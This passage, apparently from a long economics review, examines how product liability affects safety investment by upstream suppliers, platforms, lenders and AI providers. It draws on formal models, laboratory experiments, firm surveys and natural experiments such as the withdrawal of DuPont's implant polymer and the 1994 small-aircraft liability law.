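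For example, suppose a merchant can spend $6 a unit to reduce expected harm from $20 to $10. A merchant who pays all the damages saves $10 and makes the improvement. If a new law makes the platform pay half, the merchant would save only $5, so it leaves the product as it is. The platform would also save $5, but the merchant still has too little reason to make the improvement unless the platform can require it or offer a discount to merchants who make it.

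This result differs from Hua and Spier's because the two models shift liability in different ways. In Hua and Spier's model, the platform pays only the damages that the business can't, so its liability adds to the business's own. In the example above, the platform takes over damages that the merchant could have paid. A court that wants the platform to screen merchants without making the merchants careless should therefore collect from the merchant first. Hay and Spier recommend the same order for users and manufacturers.

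Hua and Spier still disagree with Zennyo about sellers that can't pay for the harm they cause. Such sellers are Hua and Spier's main reason for holding platforms liable, whereas Zennyo finds that mandatory platform liability is less likely to benefit consumers when sellers can't pay. The disagreement narrows when Zennyo lets the platform invest in screening out these sellers, because liability then encourages screening and brings larger gains. Zennyo also judges liability by whether consumers are better off, while Hua and Spier count the profits of the platform and its sellers as well. Under both models, the case for holding an AI provider liable seems stronger if the provider can tell which of its customers couldn't pay for the harm they might cause.

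Banks that lend to polluting companies face a similar problem. *How Liable Should a Lender Be?* (Pitchford, 1995) shows that making the lender pay for a borrower's accidents can lead to more accidents. In this model, the lender can't dictate the borrower's precautions, and an accident bankrupts the borrower. The lender charges more for the loan to cover its expected damages, but it can collect the extra only if there is no accident. The borrower therefore has less to gain from avoiding one.

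Suppose a factory owner will make $100,000 after repaying an ordinary loan if there is no accident, and nothing if there is one. A $4,000 precaution lowers the chance of an accident from 10 percent to 5 percent. The owner takes the precaution because it is worth $5,000 to him. Now suppose the lender must pay $500,000 after an accident. Even if the lender expects the owner to take the precaution, it faces $25,000 in expected damages and has to charge about $26,000 more if there is no accident. The owner would then make only about $74,000, which reduces the value of the precaution to about $3,700. He skips it, so making the lender liable has raised the chance of an accident from 5 percent to 10 percent.

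In Pitchford's model, partial lender liability works best, as does a rule that makes owners put enough of their own money into the business. In a 2001 reply to critics, Pitchford accepted that the harmful effect weakens when lenders have more bargaining power. Such a lender already profits from the loan, so it can afford to reward a borrower who avoids accidents. In later models, the lender can also penalise the borrower for small spills before a large one happens, provided that small spills are a sign of poor care and the borrower can't hide them.

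Evidence from American lenders goes against Pitchford's prediction. In 1990 a federal appeals court held that lenders could owe clean-up costs if they merely had the capacity to influence how a borrower handled hazardous waste. Congress rejected that test in 1996 and protected lenders that didn't take part in management. In *Fresh Start or Fresh Water*, Bellon (2021) compared factories in the states bound by the 1990 decision with factories elsewhere. Pollution rose in those states once their lenders faced less liability, whereas it would have fallen if Pitchford's effect had dominated. In the paper's 2026 version, investment in pollution control fell by 14.7 percent. Bellon argues that lenders had been pressing their borrowers to pollute less and then had less reason to do so.

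An API provider has more control than Pitchford's lender, since it can read logs and cut off a careless customer without waiting for an accident. But a rule that bases liability on control may lead a firm to give up control. Hua and Spier mention this risk for platforms that avoid monitoring and for companies that hire subcontractors instead of employees. Their model doesn't include it, because the platform's power to audit is fixed. An AI developer could likewise give up control by monitoring less or by publishing its model's weights.

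### How an AI provider gets paid for safety

An AI provider can also make the model itself safer, which benefits every company that builds on it. Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, asks whether a provider that isn't liable for accidents will invest enough in safety. The provider still has a reason to invest, because its customers will pay more for a safer model. But it may invest too little, because it bears the whole cost and receives only part of the gain.

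The model has one AI provider and several competing companies. Tsoy's example is a group of travel agencies that use chatbots to deal with customers. A chatbot might damage its agency's reputation by giving bad legal advice about cancelling a booking. The provider first decides how much to spend on safety training, then bargains with each agency separately over the fee for using its AI model. Each agency then decides how much further safety training to do for its own chatbot, and finally the agencies compete for customers.

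An agency's cost for each unit it sells is

*a* + *b*/(*k* + *n*<sup>*ρ*</sup>)<sup>*β*</sup>.

Here *n* is the number of safety examples on which the provider trains the model, and *k* is the number that the agency adds. The exponent *ρ* is between 0 and 1 because the provider's general examples are less useful for the agency's task than the agency's own. If *ρ* is 0.5, 10,000 of the provider's examples are worth 100 of the agency's. The exponent *β* determines how fast accidents decline as training increases. The accident costs that training can reduce are *b*, and *a* is the cost of production and of accidents that training cannot prevent.

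This formula suits frequent, fairly small errors, such as rude replies and unqualified advice, whose average cost a company can build into its prices. Tsoy excludes catastrophic risks. A catastrophe could cost more than every company in the chain is worth, but the model has no limit on what a company can pay.

The provider may underinvest because it has to pay for a safety improvement before it negotiates its fees with the agencies. Suppose an improvement would cost $2 million and be worth $300,000 to each of ten agencies. The total benefit would be $3 million, so the industry as a whole would gain. If the provider and the agencies have equal bargaining power, each agency agrees to pay half of its gain, or $150,000. The provider would collect $1.5 million and lose $500,000, so it doesn't make the improvement. The agencies would be better off paying the full cost together, but each negotiates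 alone.

Tsoy finds that providers invest more in safety when they charge a flat subscription than when they charge for each token (the small pieces of text that a language model processes). A fee for each token raises the agency's cost for every sale, so the agency sells less. A subscription doesn't have this effect, so the provider can collect more of the gain from a safer model.

Underinvestment by the provider doesn't always make the chatbots less safe. In the model, each agency has a target level of safety and adds whatever training is needed to reach it. As long as the agencies are doing some training of their own, they make up for what the provider leaves out, and the chatbots end up equally safe. The industry still wastes money, because ten agencies separately do what the provider could have done once. The chatbots become less safe only if the provider would otherwise have gone beyond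 the agencies' target.

Competition makes the agencies invest more in safety themselves. An agency with fewer accidents has lower costs and takes customers from its rivals, so agencies generally spend more on safety than would maximise the industry's total profit. That profit doesn't account for harm to people who receive no compensation. In this model, an agency has no reason to prevent a kind of harm it would never have to pay for, or to pay the provider to prevent it.

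### Adding liability and moving it

In an appendix, Tsoy makes the provider liable too. The provider's accident costs have the same form as the agencies', with one part that training can reduce and one that it can't. The provider and each agency then bargain over the agency's safety training as well as the fee, because the provider wants its customers to be careful.

If the law adds liability for the provider and leaves the agencies' liability unchanged, it has two opposing effects on the incentive to invest in safety. The direct effect is that accidents cost the provider and agencies more in total, so preventing them is worth more. But liability also makes the product less profitable, which indirectly weakens the incentive because the agencies sell less of it and a safety improvement brings a return on fewer sales.

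Suppose the customer willing to pay the most for an agency's product would pay $100. Production and unpreventable accidents cost $40 a unit, and preventable accidents would add $2 if nobody did any extra safety training. In Tsoy's formulas, the incentive to invest is proportional to the $60 margin times the $2 of preventable costs, or 60 × 2 = 120. If a law makes the provider liable for another $1 of preventable costs, the figure rises to 60 × 3 = 180, and the chain invests more in safety. If the law instead makes the provider liable for $10 of unpreventable costs and 20 cents of preventable ones, it imposes about ten times as much liability, but the figure falls to 50 × 2.20 = 110, and the chain invests less than it did before the law.

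Sales would also fall by about a sixth under the second law, so there might be fewer accidents overall even though each sale was slightly more dangerous. The example still shows why it matters which accidents a provider has to pay for. Under a well-run negligence rule, the provider's new liability would mostly cover preventable costs, and the direct effect would probably dominate. Strict liability covers both kinds of accident and is more likely to shrink the market.

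The result is different if the law only moves existing liability from the agencies to the provider. Suppose accidents cost an agency $10 for every thousand conversations, and a new law makes the provider pay $6 of that. The provider passes this on by raising its fee by $6, so the agency's total cost stays at $10. Both companies make the same profit as before, and neither changes its investment in safety. The liability still encourages safety, but only as much as it did when the agencies bore all of it.

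The fee cancels out the law in this way only if the contract can fix how much safety training the agency does. Without such a clause, an agency that had handed over 60 percent of its accident costs would have less reason to train its chatbot, as in Zennyo's model. The agency must also have been able to pay the damages itself. If it couldn't, making the provider pay the shortfall moves a cost from the victim to the two companies, which gives both of them a reason to prevent accidents. The API fee would rise whether or not these conditions hold, so a higher fee after a change in the law is poor evidence that liability has failed.

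Tsoy argues that if agencies can switch providers, but only at some cost, competition among providers will let them negotiate lower fees but won't change safety investment. An open-weight model also strengthens the agencies' bargaining position. But if they adopt it, the chatbots will generally be less safe than under a provider that keeps investing, because each agency has to pay for any further safety training alone.

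### Why one model predicts that weak rules backfire

A government can also require a minimum level of safety, whether or not anyone has been harmed. In Tsoy's model, such a rule never lowers total investment in safety. According to Tsoy, *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) also models an upstream provider, but finds that weak regulation can make the final product less safe. This can happen only if some company in the chain cuts its own safety work by more than the rule makes the others add.

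This can't happen in Tsoy's model. If the required level is below what the agencies would choose anyway, nothing changes. If it is higher, each agency has to make up any shortfall left by the provider. Each example the provider supplies then saves the agencies money, and the provider collects part of that saving through its fees, so it invests at least as much as before. A rule that applies directly to the provider may lead the agencies to reduce their training, but never by more than the provider has added.

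Tsoy attributes the disagreement to differences between the models. Laufer and his co-authors model a single downstream company, assume the cost of safety follows a quadratic formula, and don't directly model competition or bargaining. Tsoy models several competing companies, makes the cost of training proportional to the amount of data, and takes the accident formula from research on how AI models improve with more data. Because so many assumptions change at once, the comparison can't isolate which one prevents the backfiring. Tsoy also assumes that more safety training never makes a model less useful. If it did, a provider might have a reason to leave safety training to its customers.

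Neither model uses data on how AI companies have responded to regulation or lawsuits. Tsoy also assumes perfect enforcement, with audits that detect every breach and fines large enough to make breaches unprofitable. Even then, a rule can be too strict, because each company's profits fall as the required level rises. At some point the agencies stop using the model or the provider leaves the market.

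## Laboratory experiments and surveys of firms

Experimenters have tested economic models of liability by giving students money, letting them spend some of it on preventing an accident, and varying who pays if the accident happens. Liability makes the students more careful, but by less than the models predict, partly because many of them take care even when they wouldn't have to pay for an accident. In surveys, manufacturers report improving products because of liability about as often as they report dropping them.

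### Paying to prevent an accident

In *An Experimental Study of Single-Actor Accidents*, Kornhauser and Schotter (1990) had 113 subjects repeatedly choose how much to spend on care. More spending lowered the chance of an accident. Under strict liability, a subject who had an accident paid a fixed sum. Under negligence, the subject paid only if they had spent less than a standard announced by the experimenters. In theory both rules lead to the same care. But subjects under negligence kept steadily to the standard for 35 rounds, provided it was at or not too far above the efficient level, while those under strict liability spent too much at first and too little by the end. An announced number is probably easier to follow than one's own estimate of a rare loss, but courts rarely give manufacturers such a number before an accident.

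Nobody was hurt in that experiment, but the one in *Relative Performance of Liability Rules* (Angelova, Armantier and colleagues, 2013) had real victims. The researchers recruited 192 students at the University of Jena and sent home the 12 who did worst on an arithmetic task, so that the others would feel they had earned their money. An injurer started with 40 units and, in each of five rounds, faced a 5 percent chance of an accident that would wipe out another student's money. Paying 1 unit cut the chance to 1 percent for that round. Everybody made the injurer's choices before learning which role they had, and then played the five rounds again.

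In half of the sessions the victim had 30 units. An injurer who must pay for the loss saves 0.04 × 30 = 1.2 units in expected damages by taking the precaution, which costs 1. Under negligence the saving is larger, 0.05 × 30 = 1.5, because a careful injurer owes nothing. A purely self-interested injurer should therefore always pay for care under either rule and never without liability. The table combines these sessions with the others, where the victim had 50 units and the predictions were the same. Its last column gives the average chance of an accident, calculated from the observed choices.

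| Rule | Predicted rate of care | Observed rate of care | Resulting chance of an accident per round |
|---|---|---|---|
| No liability | 0% | 50% | 3.0% |
| Strict liability | 100% | 66% | 2.4% |
| Negligence | 100% | 70% | 2.2% |

Liability cut the chance of an accident from 3 percent to a little over 2 percent, a smaller drop than the predicted fall from 5 percent to 1 percent. The difference between strict liability and negligence was small enough to be due to chance. Without liability, students who called themselves selfish took less care than the rest, but with liability this difference disappeared. So the rules worked mainly on the students who cared least about the victim. If companies behave more like the selfish students than like the average one, the experiment understates liability's effect on them, but that is a guess based on the behaviour of undergraduates.

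When the victim had 50 units, more than the injurer could pay, the rate of care barely changed. It was 64 percent instead of 68 under strict liability, and 72 percent instead of 69 under negligence. This is not evidence against the judgment-proof problem, because the injurers still had 35 to 40 units to lose, which made the precaution worth buying. Under strict liability it stops being worth buying only when the injurer has less than 25 units, and none of the students had that little when choosing.

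Liability may also change how much people care about their victims. In *Law and Norms*, Deffains, Espinosa and Fluet (2019) had subjects choose between actions that paid them but could cost strangers money. A liability rule made the subjects give more weight to the strangers' losses, even when enforcement was too weak to make the harmful action unprofitable. Angelova and colleagues found a hint of the opposite. In the second set of rounds, students without liability took more care when the victim had more to lose, whereas students under liability did not.

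### Sharing liability with someone who cannot pay

Few experiments have more than one injurer. Garcia, Jacob and Lambert (2021), in *Efficiency of sharing liability rules*, come closest to testing residual liability. They put 240 students in Strasbourg into pairs for 20 rounds. Every round, each pair caused a joint loss of 500*e*<sup>−0.1(*x* + *y*)</sup>, where *x* and *y* were the two students' levels of care, from 0 to 23. Each further step of care cost more than the last. Under one rule, each student paid half of the loss, up to the money they had. Under the other, joint and several liability, a student who could pay also covered whatever the partner could not.

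Students who could not pay for the loss soon stopped taking care, which is known as the judgment-proof problem. In pairs where one student had 80 units and the other had 20, neither could gain by preventing the loss, because they would keep more by spending nothing and letting the court take their assets. The richer students in these pairs began at a care level of about 8 and had fallen almost to zero by the last round, so they seem to have learned this by playing.

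The pairs in which one student had 120 units and the other 20 tested residual liability. Having to cover the poorer student's share should have raised the richer student's care from 16.1 to 19.6. It rose only from 15.5 to 15.9, a difference that could easily be chance, and the average loss was about the same under both rules. Garcia and colleagues suggest that the richer students had less to make up for, because their partners took more care than predicted, 3.1 on average under joint and several liability. This explains less than half of the shortfall, since the richer student's best choice against a partner at 3.1 was still about 18 according to the formulas. By the last round, the partners' care had dropped to 1.6 and the richer students' care was still 15.6, about three below their best choice.

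This result is disappointing for residual liability, but the students acted in parallel, and neither sold anything to the other. They faced none of the price competition that rewards safer designs in Hay and Spier's model, and they had no customers to screen or refuse. The experiment tests only whether people take more care when they must pay for more of the loss.

Dividing the damages among several parties can also weaken liability. Dillbary, Metcalf and Stoddard (2021), in *Incentivized Torts*, tested this on more than 200 subjects in groups of five. Four members of each group could either keep 24 tokens or swap them for 35 by doing something that destroyed the fifth member's 24 tokens. In the sessions with liability, those who did the harm split the cost of compensating the victim. Someone who acted alone ended up with 11 tokens, two people with 23 each, three with 27 and four with 29,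 so they gained only if at least three took part. In the neutrally worded version, very few subjects were willing to act alone or with one other person, but 92 percent were willing if two others joined them. Most chose the harmful option even when they didn't know what the others would do.

Dillbary and colleagues conclude that liability shared by a group can encourage the harm it is meant to prevent. The result looks worse than it is because of the payoffs they chose. The victim loses 24 tokens however many people take part, while three participants gain 33 in total, so with three or more participants the gains exceed the loss and an ideal rule would allow the harm. Still, the subjects clearly noticed that sharing reduced each person's liability, and suppliers that split the damages probably would too.

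### Lawsuits compared with criminal fines

Cardi, Penfield and Yoon (2012), in *Does Tort Law Deter Individuals?*, asked more than 700 first-year law students how likely they were to do various risky things, such as lending house guests a boat without giving them life jackets. Some had read that there would be no legal consequences, some that they might face a large criminal fine, and some that they might be sued and have to pay for any injury. A fourth group read nothing about the law. The threat of a fine made students say they were much less likely to take the risks, but the threat of a lawsuit had no significant effect.

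The legal scholar John Goldberg, reviewing the study for Jotwell, a site on new legal scholarship, objected to its wording. The students who might be sued also read that there were "no laws or rules against" the acts. Goldberg argued that this turned tort liability into a fee for permitted behaviour, whereas real negligence law forbids carelessness. His objection is stronger because Deffains and his co-authors found that liability rules influence people beyond the money at stake.

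The survey gave no probability for either the fine or the damages, and respondents had nothing at stake. A student imagining a weekend at the lake has little reason to work out an expected loss, whereas a manufacturer has lawyers and an insurer whose job is to calculate it. The study is therefore better evidence about careless individuals, including some downstream users, than about upstream firms.

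### What manufacturers report

Surveys can ask firms directly about their decisions, but the results depend on what firms choose to say. In an early survey, the staff of the US National Commission on Product Safety questioned household-product manufacturers that had been sued over poor designs or instructions. Many of the replies were unhelpful. In their 1970 report, the staff found no case in which a company had changed a design or warning in direct response to a court decision, but they also found only one company still using a design that a court had judged defective. Perhaps the others had changed their products before the verdict, or had dropped the old designs for commercial reasons.

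For RAND's *Designing Safer Products* (1983), George Eads and Peter Reuter interviewed product safety officials at nine large manufacturers. They concluded that liability was the most fundamental of the outside social pressures on design. Their interviews only partly support this, because regulation and reputation also influenced the companies, and only one of the nine seems to have made its designs much safer because of liability.

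The Conference Board, a business research organisation, ran larger surveys. Risk managers at 232 major corporations answered its 1987 survey. About 32 percent of the companies had made a product's design safer because of liability, 37 percent had improved labels and 22 percent had changed how they manufactured or operated. The Board concluded that liability did business little harm. It then surveyed 2,000 chief executives, apparently because business leaders were unhappy with that conclusion. About 270 replied, and the Board reached the opposite conclusion. The National Academies, which advise the US government on science, give the number of chief executives surveyed as 500 rather than 2,000.

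| What the company did | Because of liability it had experienced | Because of liability it expected |
|---|---|---|
| Improved warnings | 47% | 21% |
| Discontinued product lines | 36% | 11% |
| Made products safer | 35% | 19% |
| Redesigned products | 33% | 13% |
| Decided against new products | 30% | 9% |

Warnings, usually the cheapest response, are the most common, and withdrawal is about as common as redesign. The difference between the columns is more surprising. Firms cite past experience about two to three times as often as expected damages, although the models assume they act on the damages they expect. An interview in the early 1990s with the risk manager of a large American supermarket chain may help explain this. The manager said that management often rejected safety proposals whose only visible benefit was customer goodwill, but usually approved one when the risk office could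 show that it would have prevented a recent claim. If AI companies work the same way, their safety teams will find it easier to get money after a costly judgment than before one.

These percentages are not very reliable. By the count of 270 replies, only about one chief executive in seven responded, and those with a grievance against lawsuits had the most reason to respond. When the consulting firm Egon Zehnder telephoned 101 senior executives in 1987, more than half said the threat of liability had led their companies to add safety features, well above either Conference Board figure. Executives may also credit liability for changes that regulators or customers would have forced anyway, or blame it for dropping a product that sold badly. None of the surveys measured whether injuries fell.

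A count of withdrawn products also doesn't show whether the public lost anything. The public probably did lose when Bendectin was withdrawn, since it was apparently the only effective drug for nausea in pregnancy. Its maker won almost all the lawsuits blaming it for birth defects but withdrew it because of the cost of fighting them. The loss is less clear in the case of Monsanto, which feared future claims and decided not to sell an insulation material that could have replaced asbestos. Monsanto thought it a very good product, but the Environmental Protection Agency had identified it as a possible carcinogen. Garber (1993), in *Product Liability and the Economics of Pharmaceuticals and Medical Devices*, drew partly on interviews at three drug companies and found that liability in these industries both encouraged safer designs for medical devices and drove out products that doctors generally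 thought beneficial.

Few surveys cover what firms demand of one another. In one that did, the insurer Chubb surveyed executives and risk managers at 212 American companies, as reported by PropertyCasualty360 (2008). Only 13 percent said they were testing imported products, and 10 percent required foreign suppliers to carry liability insurance in the US and Canada. Fewer still had stopped importing certain products or changed suppliers. Some of the companies may have imported nothing, so the shares among importers could be higher. Even so, the figures give little support to the idea that intermediaries routinely press their suppliers for safety.

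*Product Liability and Innovation* (National Academies, 1994) reports that some designers of small aircraft moved liability downstream by selling kits instead of finished planes. This made the buyer the manufacturer and limited claims over manufacturing defects and some design defects. Some kits included instructions for setting up separate companies to build, own and operate the plane. The Academies doubted that a plane built in a garage was as safe as one from Cessna's factory. None of these surveys covers AI developers, but a developer that publishes a model's weights and leaves others to build the product is in a similar position to a kit designer.

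## Natural experiments in product liability

When a bankruptcy, court ruling or new law changes liability for some firms but not for similar ones, economists can observe how firms respond instead of relying on what managers say in surveys. They call such an event a natural experiment and usually study it by difference-in-differences, which compares the change over time in the affected group with the change in the unaffected one. In the case that most resembles selling a general-purpose AI model, lawsuits led chemical companies to stop supplying the makers of medical implants. By contrast, lawsuits against makers of finished medical devices seem to have led those firms to introduce safer devices.

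### How one failed implant cut off supplies to others

In the 1980s the American company Vitek was the leading maker of artificial jaw joints. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, approved Vitek's implant in 1983, and surgeons quickly adopted it. Several years later they noticed that the implants were breaking up and that patients were losing bone. In January 1990 the FDA advised Vitek to warn surgeons against implanting any more. Vitek, facing many lawsuits, filed for bankruptcy that June.

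The patients and their spouses then brought 651 lawsuits against DuPont, the chemical company that had supplied the polymer (a plastic) in the implants, according to *When does product liability risk chill innovation?* (Galasso and Luo, 2019). Each implant contained about five cents' worth of DuPont's material, and DuPont had earned a few thousand dollars in total from the implants. It won every case that went to trial, but the litigation took ten years and cost more than $40 million.

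DuPont had told medical customers since the 1950s that its materials were not made for medical use and that they had to rely on their own judgment. It counted on legal protections such as the component parts doctrine. These defenses succeeded in court, but DuPont still had to pay for its defense. More care would probably have done little to reduce that cost, since patients sued DuPont because Vitek had no money, not because the polymer was badly made. The surest way to avoid another decade of lawsuits was to stop selling to companies like Vitek.

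Other suppliers drew the same conclusion, especially as patients with silicone breast implants were suing silicone suppliers at the time. Dow Chemical and Dow Corning stopped supplying makers of permanent implants in 1992. In January 1993 DuPont wrote to its customers that it would phase out such sales within about a year. In an industry survey, about 60 percent of suppliers were unwilling to sell to implant makers, citing fear of lawsuits as their main reason. The withdrawal also affected makers of unrelated implants, such as pacemakers and heart valves. An executive at the device maker Medtronic complained that even some computer chip manufacturers were refusing to sell chips for implants.

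Many of the suppliers that stayed in the market passed the risk on to buyers, who had to sign indemnity agreements (promises to cover the supplier's losses) and prove in advance that they had enough insurance and other assets to honour them. The suppliers were screening customers for their ability to pay rather than for the safety of their implants. Galasso and Luo mention no supplier that made its material safer or began inspecting its customers' designs.

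They use a simple model to show when a supplier will leave instead of raising its price. Suppose the polymer costs nothing to produce and the most that implant makers would pay for a batch is spread evenly between $0 and $100. Without liability, the supplier earns most by charging $50, and half of the makers buy. If each batch brings $40 in expected legal costs, the most profitable price is $70, and only 30 percent buy. Once expected legal costs exceed $100 a batch, no maker will pay enough to cover them, so the supplier leaves. DuPont was far past that point, with $40 million in legal costs against a few thousand dollars in sales.

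In the model, the supplier can charge implant makers a special price, but polymer suppliers rarely did so in practice. Implant makers could often buy the same plastic through wholesalers, and negotiating separate contracts with many small customers was expensive. A supplier that raised its price for everyone would have sold less to car and textile companies, which were worth vastly more to it, while leaving the implant market cost almost nothing by comparison.

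### The effect on implant research

Galasso and Luo measured the damage by counting applications for US patents on medical devices from 1985 to 1995. They sorted 46,645 patents into 2,696 narrow categories and classified a category as implants if at least 80 percent of its patents concerned them. They left out jaw and breast implants, where the failures themselves might have discouraged research. Then they compared how patent applications changed after 1990 in the remaining implant categories with how they changed in other medical devices.

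From 1990 onwards, the average implant category had 0.56 fewer patents a year than the 1.54 it would have had if implants had kept pace with other devices, a fall of 36 percent. Patenting in the two groups had moved together before 1990. The gap then widened each year as more suppliers withdrew, and by 1995 it was about four times as large as in 1990.

The 36 percent is a shortfall relative to the implant patenting expected without the lawsuits. The averages in the 2019 version imply that implant patenting rose by about half, from roughly 0.65 to 0.98 patents per category a year, while patenting of other devices rose by about three quarters, from 1.17 to 2.06. Galasso and Luo assume that without the lawsuits both groups would have gained the same number of patents. If both groups would instead have grown by the same percentage, the shortfall in implants was only about 14 percent.

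The abstract of the published version, Galasso and Luo (2022), describes the effect as large and negative but gives no percentage. The paper's online appendix repeats several of the 2019 estimates with slightly revised data and mostly similar results. It also reports two models based on percentage changes. One implies a shortfall of about 14 percent, which is only borderline significant, and the other about 27 percent. The suppliers' withdrawal probably held back implant research, but perhaps by much less than the best-known figure.

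Implant makers might also have cut research because they feared lawsuits themselves or because patients no longer wanted implants. To separate these explanations from a shortage of materials, Galasso and Luo compare American firms with foreign ones. A foreign firm selling implants in the United States faced the same patients and courts as an American one, but could more easily buy materials from suppliers abroad. Relative to other devices, implant patenting fell by about 0.45 patents per category a year among American firms and about 0.11 among foreign firms. American firms held more patents to begin with, but not enough to explain a fourfold difference.

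Other evidence supports the same conclusion. Implants that depended on polymers fell further behind than implants that didn't, and hospital surveys showed no significant drop in implant operations. Applications to the FDA to sell the riskiest class of implants also fell, by about half in Galasso and Luo's preferred estimate. The timing fits less well, because implant patenting began to lag in 1990, two years before Dow withdrew and three before DuPont did. Implant makers may have seen the shortage coming, but some of the early decline could reflect fear of being sued.

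The suppliers seem to have continued their own research. Galasso and Luo found no significant fall in patents on the affected polymers, either for the industry or for DuPont alone. Their estimate for the industry is imprecise, so a drop of up to about a fifth remains possible. Still, one would expect little change, because implants brought in such a small part of the suppliers' revenue.

The study used patents to measure innovation and did not measure injuries. Fewer new implants may have meant fewer failures like Vitek's. Galasso and Luo estimate that the missing devices would have been worth between $4.1 billion and $11.9 billion a year in four product groups, including hip joints and pacemakers, but this doesn't fully count the injuries they might have caused. The withdrawal was not aimed at the most dangerous products. Patenting fell behind for firms of every size and for both minor and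 frequently cited inventions. The six largest device firms were hurt least, perhaps because they could offer suppliers better insurance or buy materials abroad.

### The 1998 exemption for suppliers

Congress responded in August 1998 with the Biomaterials Access Assurance Act. It exempts suppliers of raw materials and components for implants from liability if the material is not itself dangerous or defective and the supplier took no part in designing, testing or producing the implant. The common law already offered similar protection, as DuPont's victories showed. The Act added a way for a supplier to get out of a lawsuit before running up years of legal costs. In the 18 years after it passed, suppliers invoked it in five cases and won all of them.

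The patenting gap between implants and other devices stayed about the same size until the end of the 1990s. It began to narrow in 2000 as implant patenting recovered, and had closed by 2002. Implant patenting did not overshoot afterwards, so Galasso and Luo think the inventions missing from the 1990s were lost rather than delayed.

They don't claim that the Act caused the recovery. By then, implant makers had found other suppliers and materials and had offered suppliers stronger indemnities, and the lawsuits against DuPont were ending. The recovery does suggest that short supply contributed to the decline, since American firms, which had suffered most from the shortage, also recovered most.

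The Act also gives suppliers a reason to stay out of safety work, a drawback that the patent figures don't measure. A polymer maker that helps an implant company test its device risks losing the exemption, even though its expertise might expose a fault. Other rules that base liability on control create the same incentive. A similar exemption for AI developers could discourage them from helping deployers test their applications.

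Galasso and Luo name AI as a field where suppliers could withdraw in the same way. They expect a large supplier to withdraw when it serves many industries, its customers in the risky industry are often small enough to go bankrupt, and neither side can predict the harm well enough to write a contract about it. A developer that sells model access to medical start-ups fits this description. But an API provider can more easily than DuPont charge medical customers a higher price and monitor how they use its product. It may also earn enough from medicine to make staying worthwhile.

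### Why a drug company's liability can increase sales

The polymer suppliers could at least refuse to serve one industry. But a company that sells the same product everywhere at one price may hardly react when a single state increases the company's liability, while its customers in that state become less careful. *Unintended Consequences of Products Liability* (Helland, Lakdawalla and colleagues, 2020) finds signs of this in the American market for prescription drugs.

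Suppose a drug does $10 of expected harm per prescription, and courts in 50 states of equal size make the drug company and the doctor pay $5 each. The company adds its $5 to the national price. One state then changes its law so that the company pays $8 and the doctor $2. The company's average liability across the country rises by only six cents, so it raises the price by that amount and leaves its warnings as they are. Doctors in that state now face $2 in liability plus the $5.06 included in the price, a total of $7.06 for a drug that still does $10 of harm, so they prescribe more of it.

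If all 50 states had made the same change, the price would have risen by $3 and cancelled out the doctors' savings, as the fee does in Tsoy's model of AI providers. Because the drug has one national price, patients and doctors in other states pay most of the increase. States have a motive to change their laws this way because the doctors are local and the drug company usually isn't. A state could similarly protect its own software companies at the expense of an AI developer based elsewhere.

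To test the idea, Helland and his co-authors used private insurance claims from 1997 to 2007. They treated drug companies' liability as high in states that did not cap punitive damages, which courts award to punish a defendant, on top of compensation for the victim. High punitive damages can shift liability away from doctors, because plaintiffs need the doctor's testimony against the drug company and often pursue the doctor less aggressively to get it. This shift matters only where doctors have substantial liability, and many states limit that liability by capping doctors' damages for pain and suffering.

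An earlier version of the paper by Helland and colleagues compares unadjusted prescriptions per visit in states with high and low liability for drug companies. High-liability states had 7.4 percent more prescriptions per visit where damages against doctors were uncapped, and 5.2 percent fewer where those damages were capped. Helland and colleagues found similar patterns after adjusting for other differences between states and drugs.

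The increase supports their explanation, but the decrease doesn't quite fit. If one state is too small to influence a drug company and the liability of doctors there doesn't change, their model predicts no change in prescriptions. Perhaps drug companies react a little to individual states, for instance by marketing less where damages are high. The study also counts prescriptions, not injuries, and an extra prescription may do more good than harm. Doctors add a further complication, which the authors acknowledge, because patients and insurers usually pay for the drugs that doctors prescribe.

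Drug companies are an extreme case because American courts generally hold them liable only for failing to warn about a drug's dangers, not for its design, so safer design was barely an option. But the basic problem applies to any upstream firm that can't vary its product by place, including a developer that publishes one set of model weights for the whole world. An API provider can offer different terms or safeguards in different states, though doing so costs money.

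### What happened when liability for older planes ended

By the early 1990s, people injured in small planes could sue the manufacturer over almost any aircraft it had ever made, including planes decades old. The General Aviation Revitalization Act of 1994 ended manufacturers' liability for accidents in small planes more than 18 years old. Helland and Tabarrok (2012), in *Product Liability and Moral Hazard*, used the change to study the planes' owners. Moral hazard is the tendency to take less care when somebody else will bear part of the loss. Owners were slightly more protected from the loss if their families could collect from the manufacturer after a crash.

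A change in liability normally affects both the manufacturers and the people who own and fly the planes, as Tabarrok explains in Marginal Revolution's *Aviation, Liability Law, and Moral Hazard* (2013). Here the manufacturers had built the planes long before and could not change the designs, so any quick change in the accident rate of older planes had to come mainly from the owners and pilots.

Ending small-aircraft manufacturers' liability was associated with a fall of about 13.6 percent in the probability of an accident, according to a passage from Tabarrok quoted in Mother Jones' *The Odd Case of Liability and Small Airplanes* (2013). Owners retired older aircraft and made fewer night flights. Pilots wore seat belts and filed flight plans more often. Most of the improvement came from modest reductions in total flying and in riskier kinds of flying, so accidents fell partly because people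 used the product less, not only because they took more care.

People whose own lives were at risk responded surprisingly strongly to losing the chance to sue. The response might be larger among users who endanger only others, since fear for their own safety doesn't already make them careful. But it might also be smaller, because users who have no money and expect no compensation lose nothing when the manufacturer's liability ends. The study is most informative about users who can be hurt by the product and have something to lose.

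*Strict Product Liability and Safety* (Nelson and Drews, 2008) describes a different way in which manufacturers' liability made flying more dangerous. The industry's liability expenses rose by 775 percent between 1976 and 1986. Nelson and Drews conclude that the increase reduced sales of new small planes by 90 percent, so pilots kept flying old ones. They estimate that the ageing fleet raised the accident rate by 25 to 35 percent between 1981 and 2000. Higher prices also pushed buyers towards home-built planes, which crash more often. This supports the National Academies' doubts about planes built from kits.

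The 90 percent drop is hard to attribute to liability alone, because rising fuel prices, tax changes and a weak economy hit the industry in the same period. But even if liability caused only part of the drop, a liability law could plausibly make each new plane safer and flying as a whole more dangerous, by raising the price of new planes so much that people keep their old ones. A study that looks only at new products could easily miss this effect.

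Neither study shows that manufacturers' liability is useless. Helland and Tabarrok measured what owners did with planes that already existed, and the 1994 law left manufacturers liable for newer ones. The law probably weakened the incentive to design safe planes only a little, since manufacturers give less weight to damages they would pay far in the future, and many design faults cause accidents long before a plane is 18 years old. Yet it immediately freed manufacturers from claims over thousands of old planes they could no longer redesign.

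### When liability leads to more research or safer products

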